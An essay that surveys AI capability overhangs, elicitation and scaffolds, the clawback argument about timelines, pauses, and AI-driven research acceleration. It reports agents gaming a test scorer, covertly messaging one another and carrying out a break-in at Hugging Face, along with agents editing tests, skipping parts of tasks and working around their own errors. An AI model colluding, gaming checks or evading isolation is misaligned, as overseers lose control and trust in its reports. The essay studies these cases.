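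Users had probably been slow to find out what the models could do. *Are we in a coding overhang*, a LessWrong post from December 2025, suggests that the most advanced users were catching up with roughly tenfold improvements that depended only on their own skill. One commenter ran a standard statistical test on METR's time horizons and found that the doubling time fell from 8 months to 5 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but found no later change. An AI model wrote the test quickly, so the result is only a rough check. Another commenter reported that Opus 4.5 had left out a change that its own written plan called for, then tried to work around the resulting fault.

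*An AI Odyssey, Part 4* instead reports two improvements, one in the summer of 2025 and one in December and January. It estimates that agents' share of the author's coding effort rose from 20% in August to about 60%.

The models improved steadily until delegating to them became worthwhile, which mostly explains why people's habits changed abruptly even though scores rose smoothly. The delay between the models' release and people's reactions suggests that users also needed time to learn what to ask for.

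### Abilities that need many agents

Some abilities may not show up in a single agent, however reliable it is. The clearest example so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test with tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. Many had tasks that a fault in the test had made impossible. Some of these agents tried to cheat and found a way to leave messages for one another. This led to a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

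METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers the first days. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined the main message board. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used it to exchange over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

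The agents divided up the work. One agent issued roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the board while it was active, and others recruited agents for particular jobs. Some ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would stay on the board and help the rest. A lone agent has no reason to do this, since it couldn't use the result once the experiment had ended its run.

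METR concludes that the group of agents reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even with a very long run. It is less sure how much the coordination helped overall. The agents duplicated work and got into conflicts, and during the period METR studied, they never found the general way to fool the scorer that they were seeking. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts.

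Testing agents separately can miss what they could achieve together, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a goal depends on three discoveries, and an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making each one during its run. The chance that it makes all three is one in a billion. Testing 1,000 isolated agents raises the chance that any of them succeeds to about one in a million. If the 1,000 agents share what they find, only one of them needs to make each discovery. The chance of that is about 63% for each discovery and about 25% for all three. Only the communication between agents differs, and a tester who looked only at single runs would have no sign that it could make such a difference.

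Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, writes in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that she had assumed a few agents had escaped separately. In the typical public case from six months earlier, a single agent had edited a test so that it would pass or opened a file of answers. She felt that the incident was more than halfway from such cases to a full AI takeover, and she expects that within another six months agents will be able to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. That very large step from the earlier cases is well documented, but her forecast assumes that another will follow.

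### The case for smooth progress

Large bottlenecks should be rare in areas where many people are looking for them. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied five open-source scaffolds for coding agents, which averaged between 1.5 and 18 releases a week. With that much effort, somebody is likely to find an easy improvement soon after a model makes it possible, before many other hidden abilities come to depend on it.

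Most of the changes also seem to achieve little. The researchers tested 35 successive releases of one scaffold, Qwen Code, with the same model on 50 software repairs. The success rate did not improve significantly, and later releases used nearly twice as many tokens. The developers may have been working on convenience or security, and 50 tasks are too few to detect a gain of a few points, but a large jump in the success rate would have been hard to miss.

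Pass-or-fail scoring can also make steady progress look like a sudden jump. In *SWE Atlas*, an answer to a question about a codebase passes only if it satisfies every item on a checklist, which averages between 10 and 11 items. If a model satisfied each of 10 items independently 90% of the time, it would pass 35% of the questions. Raising its success rate on each item by 5 points, to 95%, would raise its score by 25 points, to 60%.

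The effect is stronger in long tasks, as Sinha and colleagues point out. An agent that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of completing 69 steps in a row. At 99.5% it can manage 138, and at 99.75% it can manage 277. Each doubling in length requires half the improvement in per-step accuracy that the previous one did, so progress on a test of short questions slows down while the tasks the agent can complete keep getting longer. Testers could anticipate such a change by recording how far an agent got and how often each step went wrong.

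The jump is still real, because what people can do with an agent, including harm, depends on whether it finishes the job. An attacker gains nothing from a break-in that stops at step 90 of 100, even if the number of steps the agent can complete has been rising smoothly.

The argument from many searchers is also weaker outside commercial work. Thousands of developers look for ways to make agents write better code, but far fewer look for what many supposedly isolated agents could do together. Even in that area, the July attack was less sudden than it looked from outside. According to OpenAI's account, as relayed by METR, agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May.

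## Is the hidden gap large today, and is it growing?

Fixing a bottleneck produces a large jump only if a model already has a lot of unused ability. In October 2025, LessWrong contributors disagreed about whether current models have that much. Gabriel Alfour, who had researched open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, started the exchange with *We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad*. Several readers replied that the gap was modest or had probably stopped growing. Later results support each side on different kinds of task.

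### Alfour's argument

People discovered most of GPT-3's known abilities after its release, by using the model, improving their prompts and scaffolds, and inspecting its internals. Alfour argues that AI companies now leave little time for this because they are racing to build the next model. Researchers also work far more on improving the newest models than on studying old ones such as GPT-3 or Llama 2. Companies therefore replace each model before anyone has finished exploring it. Alfour says the overhang would be much smaller if a company started its next model only once it was confident it had got the most out of its existing ones.

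Alfour also thinks people underestimate the gap because they tend to assume that what they don't know about doesn't exist. *Are we in a coding overhang* quotes a story from Boris Cherny, the creator of Claude Code, that shows how even an expert can do this. Cherny began tracking down a memory leak by hand, while a colleague asked Claude, which found and fixed it on the first attempt. Cherny wrote that new colleagues sometimes use the model best because they don't remember what older models couldn't do. Cherny has an interest in promoting Claude Code, and the story is about an unused ability more than a hidden one. Still, testers who learned to test on older models could easily make the same mistake.

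One reader asked for an example of a useful task that current models fail at but could do with better elicitation. Alfour listed methods instead of tasks: better prompts, fine-tuning, scaffolds, sampling and study of the models' internals. Alfour added that in three years people will know much more about what to do with models, so a reader's failure to think of an example now means little.

That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks the gap is zero, but it doesn't show how large the gap is. The reader's doubts came from watching models fail in ways that looked like a lack of intelligence, for instance on unfamiliar code with complicated logic, but GPT-3's failures at arithmetic looked like that too.

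### What reinforcement learning has already drawn out

In the most detailed reply, the respondent guessed that the gap had shrunk or stayed level since GPT-4, mainly because reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads a model to correct answers, so nobody has to find the right prompt. Companies now use reinforcement learning on a very large scale. For Grok 4, xAI used about as much computation on it as on the main training run. On this view, training a new model is itself a way of exploring it and should bring out most of the abilities within easy reach. This applies only to the kinds of task the training covers, and to token budgets like those it uses.

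The commenter accepted that models might be capable of much more on messy real-world tasks, where success is hard to check. But performance on trained tasks gives a rough upper limit. Suppose a developer worries that an agent could run a month-long fraud on its own. The agent can complete programming tasks that take a person a day, but only business tasks that take a person an hour. In the worst case, poor elicitation explains the whole difference, and the agent can do a day of business work. That is still far less than a month, so the developer can rule out the fraud without knowing how large the gap is.

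Better elicitation would probably help with messy work. METR (2026) found that many AI-written code changes that pass SWE-bench's automatic tests would not be good enough to merge into the projects. METR thinks better prompting and elicitation could fix many of the remaining problems with quality and house style. After Project Vend, in which a Claude agent ran a small shop, Anthropic similarly attributed many of the agent's mistakes to a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use business tools. Readers in the exchange disagreed about how much such cases prove. Developers have put much less work into scaffolds for shopkeeping than for programming, but models may also be worse at some of the skills involved.

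The upper limit has risen far since October 2025. In *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, Greenblatt (2026) estimated that the public models of March 2026, with good elicitation, had a 50% time horizon of between a month and several years on software tasks that need few new ideas and whose results are easy and cheap to check. If the developer assumed the agent could do business tasks that long, it could no longer rule out the month-long fraud.

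This limit is probably much too high. In the post, published by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, Greenblatt estimates that time horizons on these tasks are about 20 times those on METR's tasks. Horizons on typical work inside AI companies are shorter than METR's by a factor of two or three, so the horizons on these tasks are about 40 to 60 times those on typical company work. Greenblatt attributes most of the 20-fold difference to the tasks themselves and to real limits in the models. To get a reassuring answer now, a developer would have to justify using a harder set of trained tasks for the comparison, which takes judgement the original method was meant to avoid.

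The October reply allowed for larger gaps in two cases, one of which was very large run-time spending, perhaps at the level of human wages or above. It said this might be worth 6 to 12 months of progress but would be somewhat impractical. One commenter objected that GPT-5 could already be using computation sensibly and still have plenty of room to use more. AISI's later cybersecurity results fit the estimate quite well, since multiplying the budget by 20 was worth roughly 8 to 13 months. But the average run at the larger budget cost about $10, which doesn't fit the idea that such gains are impractical.

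The other was biological weapons. The commenter thought it plausible that a decent amount of elicitation effort could get much more help with them out of existing models, which would make open-weight models more dangerous than they seem. Companies have no commercial reason to train models to give this help, so the argument from reinforcement learning gives little reassurance here.

### Gaps that prompts do not reveal

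Another reader expected little from better scaffolds but worried more about later training. OpenAI's additional training of GPT-4 had helped far more than METR's scaffold work, and the reader doubted that the best scaffold of the next three years would help an open-ended agent more than waiting six months for a better model. Alfour replied that products such as Cursor and Claude Code exist for a reason. METR's later tests of Claude Code weaken that reply, at least for agents working alone.

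Reasoning models are the best evidence of a hidden gap that later training can expose. Prompts such as "Let's think step by step" brought out short chains of reasoning, but long ones required reinforcement learning. Later, training on s1, a published set of only 1,000 examples, also brought out long chains convincingly. That so few examples were enough suggests that much of the ability was already there and that years of prompting had missed it.

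The hidden gap seems to be larger in some subjects than in others. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) compared models fresh from their main training run with the best results anyone had achieved through later training. The models without later training were close to the best results on tests that depend mostly on knowledge, but far below them in mathematics and instruction following.

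The commenter who objected to the estimate for run-time spending worried more about the future than the present. Today's elicitation methods would probably fail on a sufficiently advanced system, and since most measures of AI change continuously, the methods may get worse gradually. Test scores would then keep rising while a growing part of each model's ability went unmeasured. Evaluators tend to assume that a shortfall is either harmless or deliberate underperformance, which they expect to detect. But a gradual failure of the methods could look like a series of ordinary mistakes. The commenter called the argument new and did not hold it strongly.

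Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes ways that elicitation methods could become less effective. A model might do best with strategies no human would use, so training it on human demonstrations would teach it a worse method. Fine-tuning might also need more examples than anyone has. Or a model might pick up abilities while it works on a task, in a form that ordinary training can't reproduce. Nobody has measured such a decline, so these possibilities are a reason to allow a wider margin for future models, but they aren't evidence that the gap has already grown.

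### The "mismanaged geniuses" hypothesis

The boldest recent claim that the gap is large came in April 2026, in *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*. Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) argue that existing models are already good enough for the next leap in AI, which they say people naturally expect to come from scaling up a single model. They point out that scaling has already produced superhuman abilities, and that the success of reinforcement learning suggests models can learn to handle tasks people have never solved. If so, the fault would lie in how people organise the models' work, as the title suggests.

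Their premises show that models are strong, but not that better management would produce a leap. Studies that run one model in several scaffolds give more direct support. In *ReCreate* (2026), which ran the same model in five scaffolds, the best scaffold solved 147 software issues, while the five solved 184 between them. Only 52 issues were solved by all five. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that if someone could pick the best scaffold for each task, Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.4 would both score 100% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results.

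These totals exaggerate what a manager could achieve. Nobody knows in advance which scaffold will work on a new task, and some of the gain is probably luck. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task on each run will solve it at least once in five runs 97% of the time, even if it uses the same scaffold every time.

Greenblatt's experiments come closer to what the hypothesis predicts. He wrote a program that coordinates many agents and gave it two software projects of a kind that might take 3 to 30 person-years. With one or two hours of written guidance and occasional nudges from him, the agents completed what he judged to be 3 to 12 months of useful work. They first build tests, then keep changing the software until it passes more of them, so they usually correct bad decisions later. The most basic scaffolds are not enough for this. Opus 4.5, for instance, skipped large parts of big tasks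 until he changed the prompts and scaffold to prevent it. He does not reveal what the projects were, so the results are hard for others to check.

The same agents did much worse on a research problem that needed good ideas. They made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, and spent most of their time on small adjustments. Greenblatt says that poor judgement is now the biggest obstacle to his attempts to automate safety research. One reader of his post suggested that agents do well on the huge software tasks partly because such work is easy to split up, and that they would do worse on work that could not be given to a giant team of people who each knew little about the whole. If so, the hypothesis may largely hold for work that divides easily but not for work that depends on a few good decisions.

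Theory also gives a reason to expect some gap to remain after training. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) shows that a model able to do every step of a scaffold may be unable to represent the whole computation. One of the paper's test cases is nested brackets. A program can check a long string of them by repeatedly asking a model to find and delete one matching pair until nothing is left. Each request is simple, however long the string, but a model that has to judge the whole string at once may need to be larger. Developers cannot always train such an ability into the same model, so somebody still has to write the program.

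Greenblatt now thinks the scaffolding gap on very large tasks is somewhat larger than he previously believed, and he expects scaffolds to matter more for the next generation of models. He thinks they matter most when a task would fill at least a third of the model's context window. On shorter, familiar programming tasks, scaffolds seem to add less than they did in 2024. When asked whether the gap was growing, Alfour said it had grown in some respects and shrunk in others.

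Whether the gap is growing also depends on whether it is measured as a share of the agent's ability or in hours. Suppose an agent can manage 2-hour tasks in ordinary use and 4-hour tasks with the best elicitation, and a year later it can manage 8-hour and 12-hour tasks. The share of its ability that people see has risen from half to two-thirds, but the hidden part has doubled from 2 hours to 4. A company deciding where to spend money may care about the share, but the hidden hours are often more important for safety, because a dangerous task takes a certain amount of work whatever share of the agent's ability that represents.

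### Rerunning old models

One reader proposed testing Alfour's view by checking whether the best models from 6, 12 or 18 months ago could perform at today's level with the best possible elicitation. The answer depends on whether elicitation includes further training. Alfour's list of methods includes fine-tuning, but enough fine-tuning is hard to distinguish from making a new model.

Using more tokens can make up for several months of AI progress without further training. On OpenAI's published graphs, o1 matched o3 when it used about three times as many tokens. o3 also needed about three times as many tokens to match GPT-5, released four months later, on SWE-bench and on a test of PhD-level science. If every tripling equaled four months of progress, a twentyfold increase would equal about 11 months, which is close to what AISI's cybersecurity results imply.

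These comparisons, though, give the older model a larger budget than the newer one. AISI found that the stronger model's lead grows when both models get the larger budget. So a model from six months ago can often match the newest one running on a smaller budget, but that doesn't mean it can match the newest one at its best.

The evidence on scaffolds is weaker. On CORE-Bench, Opus 4.5 matched the newer GPT-5.4 when each had the best scaffold for every task, but both scored perfectly, so the test could no longer separate them. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, a weaker OpenAI model that could revise its own tools scored 38.2, still less than Opus 4.8 scored without revising its tools. A commenter on *Are we in a coding overhang* thought current scaffolds could still be made much better, but also said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then ten months old, had been barely usable.

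The most systematic evidence on further training comes from Zhang, Jin and colleagues, who collected scores for about 7,000 versions of open-weight and other models. For each amount of computation used in the main training run, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed. They fitted this line to the open-weight models of one period and checked it against those of the next, in four periods ending in March 2025. If developers had learned to get much more out of the same computation, many more than 2% of the later models would have scored above the old line. The scores below are for 10²⁴ operations, about three times the computation used to train GPT-3.

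| Test | What it asks for | Attainable score (%) | Change over time |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 82.8 | Some early rise |
| BBH | Varied reasoning problems | 70.0 | Little |
| MMLU-Pro | Knowledge of many academic subjects | 56.3 | Little |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 53.9 | Continued rise |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 53.5 | Little |
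| GPQA | PhD-level science | 42.4 | Little |

On the four tests with little change, the share of later models on or below the line stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98%. This counts against a large, easily reached gap in those areas, at least over that period. The rise in mathematics could mean that later training was still bringing out hidden ability, but it could also come from newer models having better data in their main training run. The study compares different models with equal computation, so it can't separate the two explanations.

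None of the six tests involves an agent working with tools, so the study doesn't cover the very large tasks on which Greenblatt sees the biggest gap. The line also shows only what developers achieved with the methods they tried. As Zhang, Jin and colleagues note, a new kind of training could raise it without more computation, and past stability can't rule out such a method.

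## Does finding improvements early shorten or lengthen timelines?

In debates about AI risk, a timeline is the time left before AI systems become powerful enough to be dangerous on a very large scale. Finding a better scaffold today lets agents reach each level of ability sooner, which seems to shorten timelines. But it also leaves one fewer improvement to find later, so later progress may be slower than it would have been. In 2023 Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher whose organisation then housed the team that became METR, argued that this later slowing could offset much, perhaps all, of the harm from the early speed-up.

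### Christiano's argument

In 2023 companies were investing billions of dollars in larger language models. If they were investing only millions in agents, and agents mattered for AI's overall capabilities, a little extra spending on agents could improve AI a great deal. Christiano compared this neglect to dry tinder, because rising commercial rewards would eventually bring a rush of investment.

Developers who make the easy improvements early leave fewer for a later rush. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI progress by one day through better agents would slow later progress by about half a day, and was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days. This later slowdown, called the clawback, comes partly from later work on general-purpose agents and partly from turning agents into useful products for particular industries.

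Christiano thinks that losing a day now to regain half a day later can be worthwhile, because time is more valuable once AI systems are powerful. Many more researchers will then be working on the risks, and they will be able to study failures in systems much like the ones they worry about. Governments also respond mainly to what AI can already do. For technical work, Christiano guessed that an extra day with very powerful AI would be worth about two days in 2023, and in many cases much more. For policy, he thought that one day in 2023 was already worth far more than two days a few years earlier, and he expected the value of a day to double several more times.

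Suppose, with invented numbers, that dangerous AI is 1,000 days away, with 800 early days of weak models followed by 200 late days of powerful ones. Better agents bring the powerful models forward by 100 days, to day 700. Because developers have already made the easy improvements, the late period now lasts 250 days, and dangerous AI arrives on day 950. The timeline is 50 days shorter but contains 50 more late days. If a late day is worth two early ones, both timelines are worth 1,200 early days.

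Finding improvements early shortens the timeline unless later progress slows enough to cancel the whole speed-up. Christiano claims that a shorter timeline can still leave people better prepared.

### The trade as a formula

Let c be the clawback, in late days returned for each day of speed-up, and let v be the value of a late day measured in early days. A one-day speed-up costs one early day and returns c late days, so:

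net effect = c × v − 1 early days

The table shows the result for several values.

| Clawback (c) | Late day worth 1 early day | Worth 2 | Worth 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −0.1 | +0.8 | +2.6 |
| 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | +1.0 |
| 0.2 | −0.8 | −0.6 | −0.2 |
| 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| −0.5 | −1.5 | −2.0 | −3.0 |

Christiano's central guesses, 0.5 for the clawback and 2 for v, give a result of zero, which fits his description of himself as ambivalent. Nobody has measured either number. With v at 2, varying the clawback alone across his range changes the result from a loss of one day to a gain of 0.8 days, so the formula is more useful for finding where people disagree than for resolving the disagreement.

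Even so, Christiano advised against speeding up agents on purpose. AI developers were already looking for the same improvements, so he thought speeding up that work was a very inefficient way to improve safety. His tentative guess that better agent designs would do more good than harm also relied on a separate claim that agents are an unusually safe way to build powerful AI.

### Why some speed-ups are never paid back

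If everything that contributes to AI progress, including chips, data, money and methods, arrived one day sooner, history would run exactly as before but a day earlier. The late period would start and end a day early, so none of the lost day would be recovered. Christiano concludes that the clawback must average zero over all kinds of progress. If speeding up agents means some time is recovered later, speeding up something else must mean additional time is lost.

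Chip production probably has a negative clawback, because a factory that opens a year early keeps producing extra chips for years, and those produced during the late period shorten it. Christiano expected a clawback well below zero for hardware improvements and above zero for software progress and investment specific to AI. In general, he expected a higher clawback where investment was low, because those areas could expand more easily later.

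If AI companies bought every chip on the market, they could train larger models the next year. A further increase would have to wait until TSMC, which manufactures the chips, made more, and the one after that would have to wait for new factories.

As an extreme case, Christiano thinks the risk would be lower now if humanity had spent $250 million on training GPT-4 in 2012, with a larger research community and more of that era's weaker computers. AI would already be using a much larger share of the world's computing hardware, so further growth would be harder and governments could regulate it more easily. But by 2023 he thought speeding up AI in general did more harm than good, because society was investing far more in understanding the AI it had, and computing budgets were already set to grow alarmingly fast.

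### Agents are no longer neglected

The premise that companies invest little in agents no longer holds. Thompson dates the start of the agent era to the release of Opus 4.5 in November 2025, and argues that agents use so many tokens that the industry needs all the computing capacity it is building. Microsoft's chief executive told him that the company uses the same scaffold for GitHub, its security products and Copilot, with models from several developers. Open-source teams release new versions of coding scaffolds every week, and AI systems can search for better scaffolds for a few dollars.

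In a field this crowded, a single discovery has little effect on timelines. If another team would have found the same improvement two weeks later, finding it now speeds up progress by two weeks at most. Any time regained later would also be small.

Commercial success could also make the clawback negative. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Benjamin Todd reports that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an annual rate of 8-fold in 2026. More revenue pays for more computing power, which helps to produce better models and still more revenue, so selling a better agent today can speed up next year's training. The faster growth may not continue, because some of it comes from the rising share of Anthropic, which has been growing about tenfold a year.

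People raised a similar objection to Christiano in 2023, arguing that early acceleration creates momentum that leads to more acceleration. He replied that both theory and the previous ten years of AI pointed the other way, though he had not seen the opposing case set out in detail. Agents earned very little then, so the history he relied on did not include a product whose revenue could fund its successor on this scale.

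Reinforcement learning shows how a neglected area can run out of easy gains. *METR Time Horizons* reports that the length of task agents could complete grew about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year later on. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizeable share of computing budgets, because spending on it could then no longer grow much faster than the whole budget. That would be a large-scale example of early gains being followed by slower progress, but METR's later findings at Anthropic show progress speeding up instead. Those findings rest on a different measure, and help from AI may be hiding a slowdown.

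Christiano's premise holds up better in areas that still have few researchers, such as what large groups of agents can do together. But even in those areas, early work slows later progress only if somebody would otherwise have made the same improvement later. Companies have no commercial reason to improve agents' ability to help with biological weapons, so there may be no later rush for early work to prevent. Eliciting this ability now could simply make it available sooner.

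### When agents do the research

Agents now carry out much of the research that produces better agents, so one improvement can speed up work on the next. This speedup can continue into the late period and reduce the clawback.

Anthropic has published the most detailed figures on this. The first four measures in the table come from its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026. The last comes from *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September and the Chinese technology site IT之家 summarised in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026).

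| Measure at Anthropic | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| New code written by Claude | Low single digits (%) before February 2025 | Over 80% in May 2026 |
| Code added per engineer per day | 2024 level | 8 times as much in spring 2026 |
| How much faster Claude made a small training program run | 3 times, May 2025 | 52 times, April 2026 |
| Claude's next step judged better than the researcher's | 51%, November 2025 | 64%, April 2026 |
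| AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |

Not all of this is extra research. Anthropic says the eightfold increase in code almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code. The comparison of next steps used 129 moments chosen because the researcher had taken a wrong turn, and another copy of Claude judged which suggestion was better. In March, the median estimate among 130 research staff was that Claude made them about four times as productive, but Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

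To get the 26% figure, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records and had Claude models investigate and rate how much of each kind of work AI did. "Led" means Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised. Over 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with Claude, but Claude did none of it entirely on its own. Anthropic could easily have got the percentages wrong by using its own model as the judge, but a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months is too large to dismiss for that reason.

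None of these figures shows how fast the models themselves are improving, which METR examines in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), after 11 weeks with internal data and about 15 interviews, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its previous pace. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration, and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it.

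The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. The case for a lasting change of pace depends on models that outsiders cannot test. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that anyone who looks only at public models can argue that there was one jump, at Mythos Preview, and no lasting change.

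If the pace really has doubled, AI must be speeding up researchers by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much:

1. Models improve through more training computation and through better methods. Suppose each contributes one unit of progress a year. To double the total from two units to four while computation still contributes one, methods must contribute three. Under other reasonable assumptions the factor is about 2.5, and Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
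2. Better methods need both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and computing power stays the same, progress grows with the square root of labour. Making methods improve 2 to 3 times as fast then takes about 4 to 9 times as much labour.
3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas faster, so AI's help has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. Cotra guesses that after several months the necessary factor is about 10. Anthropic's staff informally report about 12.

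The third step describes a slowdown within a single company that offsets its earlier gains. Easy ideas do run out, but so far AI's help seems to have grown faster than the difficulty of finding new ones. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of the bottlenecks.

Even a small feedback effect changes the answer that Christiano's figures give. Suppose that for each early day lost, using up easy gains adds half a day to the late period, but faster research takes away 0.2 days. The late period then gains only 0.3 days. If a late day is worth 2 early ones, the net effect is a loss of 0.4 early days. To break even, a late day would have to be worth 3.3 early ones instead of 2.

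Christiano already expected AI to do a large share of the thinking in the late period, which would make late time more valuable but also harder to regain. He thought the two effects cancelled out. That may be right, but Anthropic's figures cover only the speed of research into making AI more capable, so they do not show whether safety work is speeding up as much.

### Computing power as the limit

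Even when agents write code quickly, researchers still have to test their ideas. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) points out that a team can prepare an experiment in hours instead of days, then have to wait for electricity, clean data and time on a chip cluster. On this view, faster researchers mostly increase the demand for hardware and for checking results.

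How tight that limit is depends on how well labour can replace computing power. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt:

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research computing power^0.45

With the same computing power, ten times as much labour speeds up software progress about 3.5 times, and a hundred times as much speeds it up about 13 times. Returns diminish, but adding labour always speeds up progress further. If every idea instead needed a fixed amount of computing power to test, extra labour would achieve nothing once all the chips were in use. The truth is probably in between, since better researchers can choose more informative experiments or test ideas on smaller models.

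Tadepalli argues that Anthropic would have had a strong incentive to increase its research computing power in step with the help from AI. Counting that increase reduces AI's share of the acceleration from METR's figure of 80% to less than half. But this assumes that Anthropic acted on that incentive. If it added chips because agents had made each chip more useful, the extra computing power is partly a result of better agents, and estimates of how better agents affect the timeline should include it in the feedback.

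Anthropic lists chips and energy among the things that could limit progress, and expects human review to become a bottleneck if people cannot check code as fast as Claude writes it. It thinks a general stall is unlikely because none of the trends it measures has levelled off yet.

Agents may also be limited in the kind of research they can do. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) argues that the gap between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended ones is growing. In the paper's first tests, expert reviewers clearly rejected leading agents' research papers. Much of METR's evidence also concerns tasks with clear answers. But much AI research consists of such tasks, including making training programs faster and raising scores, so agents could speed up progress for some time without being able to write a good paper.

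A firm limit on computing power would support Christiano's argument. If the supply of chips limits progress in the late period, better agents cannot shorten that period by much, and the clawback stays closer to his positive guess.

### How much more is late time worth?

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, gives some support to the premise that extra time is more valuable later. Amodei writes that slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models could not yet act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He calls current models an almost endless source of insight and thinks an extra year or two, used well, could greatly reduce the risk.

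If Christiano is right that time becomes more valuable as dangerous AI gets closer, his argument for speeding up agents is probably weaker in late 2026 than when he made it, unless the last days turn out to be far more valuable than the present ones. Suppose a day in 2023 is worth 1, a day now is worth 2, and a day in the last stretch before dangerous AI is worth 4. Someone who sped up agents in 2023 gave up a day worth 1 to get back part of a day worth 4. Someone who does so now gives up a day worth 2, so the relative value of late time, v, has fallen from 4 to 2. With a clawback of 0.4, the result changes from a gain of 0.6 days to a loss of 0.2 for each day given up. As v approaches 1, the clawback needed to break even also approaches 1.

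Late time is also valuable only to the extent that people use it. Christiano was not persuaded by the objection that most useful policy research comes from altruists who would work just as hard whether or not the danger was visible. He reasoned that both the amount and the quality of such research had increased as AI improved. The events of 2026 mostly support his view that attention grows as the danger becomes more visible. *AI labs ask to be slowed, Congress stirs* (Hsiao, 2026) describes AI companies asking for a coordinated slowdown and independent oversight that they say they cannot arrange alone. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, which sells these companies their chips, has suggested that the alarm about AI's hacking abilities also serves as a sales pitch. Asking for a slowdown does not mean one will happen, and METR's findings suggest that Anthropic was speeding up at the time.

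### What piles up during a pause

A common argument against pausing AI development has the same structure as Christiano's. If governments stop large training runs, factories still make chips and researchers still invent methods. When the pause ends, developers can use the accumulated chips (the hardware overhang) and methods all at once.

Suppose the computing power available for a training run triples every year, and a two-year pause stops the runs but nothing else. Without the pause, developers would have trained a model with 3 times the current computation after one year and another with 9 times after two. The pause makes them go straight to the second model, so nobody gets to test the first, learn from its failures or see it as a warning.

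A pause has the opposite effect to a speed-up. Pausing for one day adds an early day but removes c late days, where c is the fraction of the lost time that developers later recover. If a late day is worth v early days, the net gain is 1 − c × v early days. With Christiano's central guesses this is again zero, and he says he feels a similar ambivalence about many forms of pause. If v is 2, each day of pause loses the equivalent of 0.8 early days when developers recover 90% of the lost time, and gains 0.6 when they recover only 20%.

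A pause brings dangerous AI sooner than no pause only if the clawback is above 1, meaning that faster progress afterwards cancels more than the whole delay. Developers who catch up completely are only back on the path they would have followed anyway. The overhang argument can therefore show that a pause wastes valuable time late in the timeline, but to show that a pause shortens the timeline, it would also have to explain why developers overshoot that path. A sudden rush of investment might cause that, but a stock of chips alone would not.

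Catching up also takes time. Developers need experiments to find out how to train a model nine times larger, and some problems appear only at that size. O'Shei's point about waiting for clusters applies here too, because researchers may come out of a pause with many promising ideas that they still have to test.

Companies might also buy fewer chips if they expected a long pause. That reply was probably stronger when training was the main reason to buy them. Agents now use enormous amounts of computing power to serve customers, and *Full speed ahead* (Albertson, 2026) describes construction of AI infrastructure continuing rapidly despite calls to slow down. During a pause in training, the chips would keep running existing models, and developers could move many of the chips to training when the pause ended.

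The effect of a pause depends mostly on which activities it stops. A pause limited to the largest training runs lets chips and methods accumulate. Limits on research computing power also slow the search for methods, because researchers cannot test as many. Limits on chip production go further, since Christiano expects a negative clawback for hardware. If c is −0.5 and v is 2, each day of hardware delay is worth two early days, because it lengthens the late period as well as the early one.

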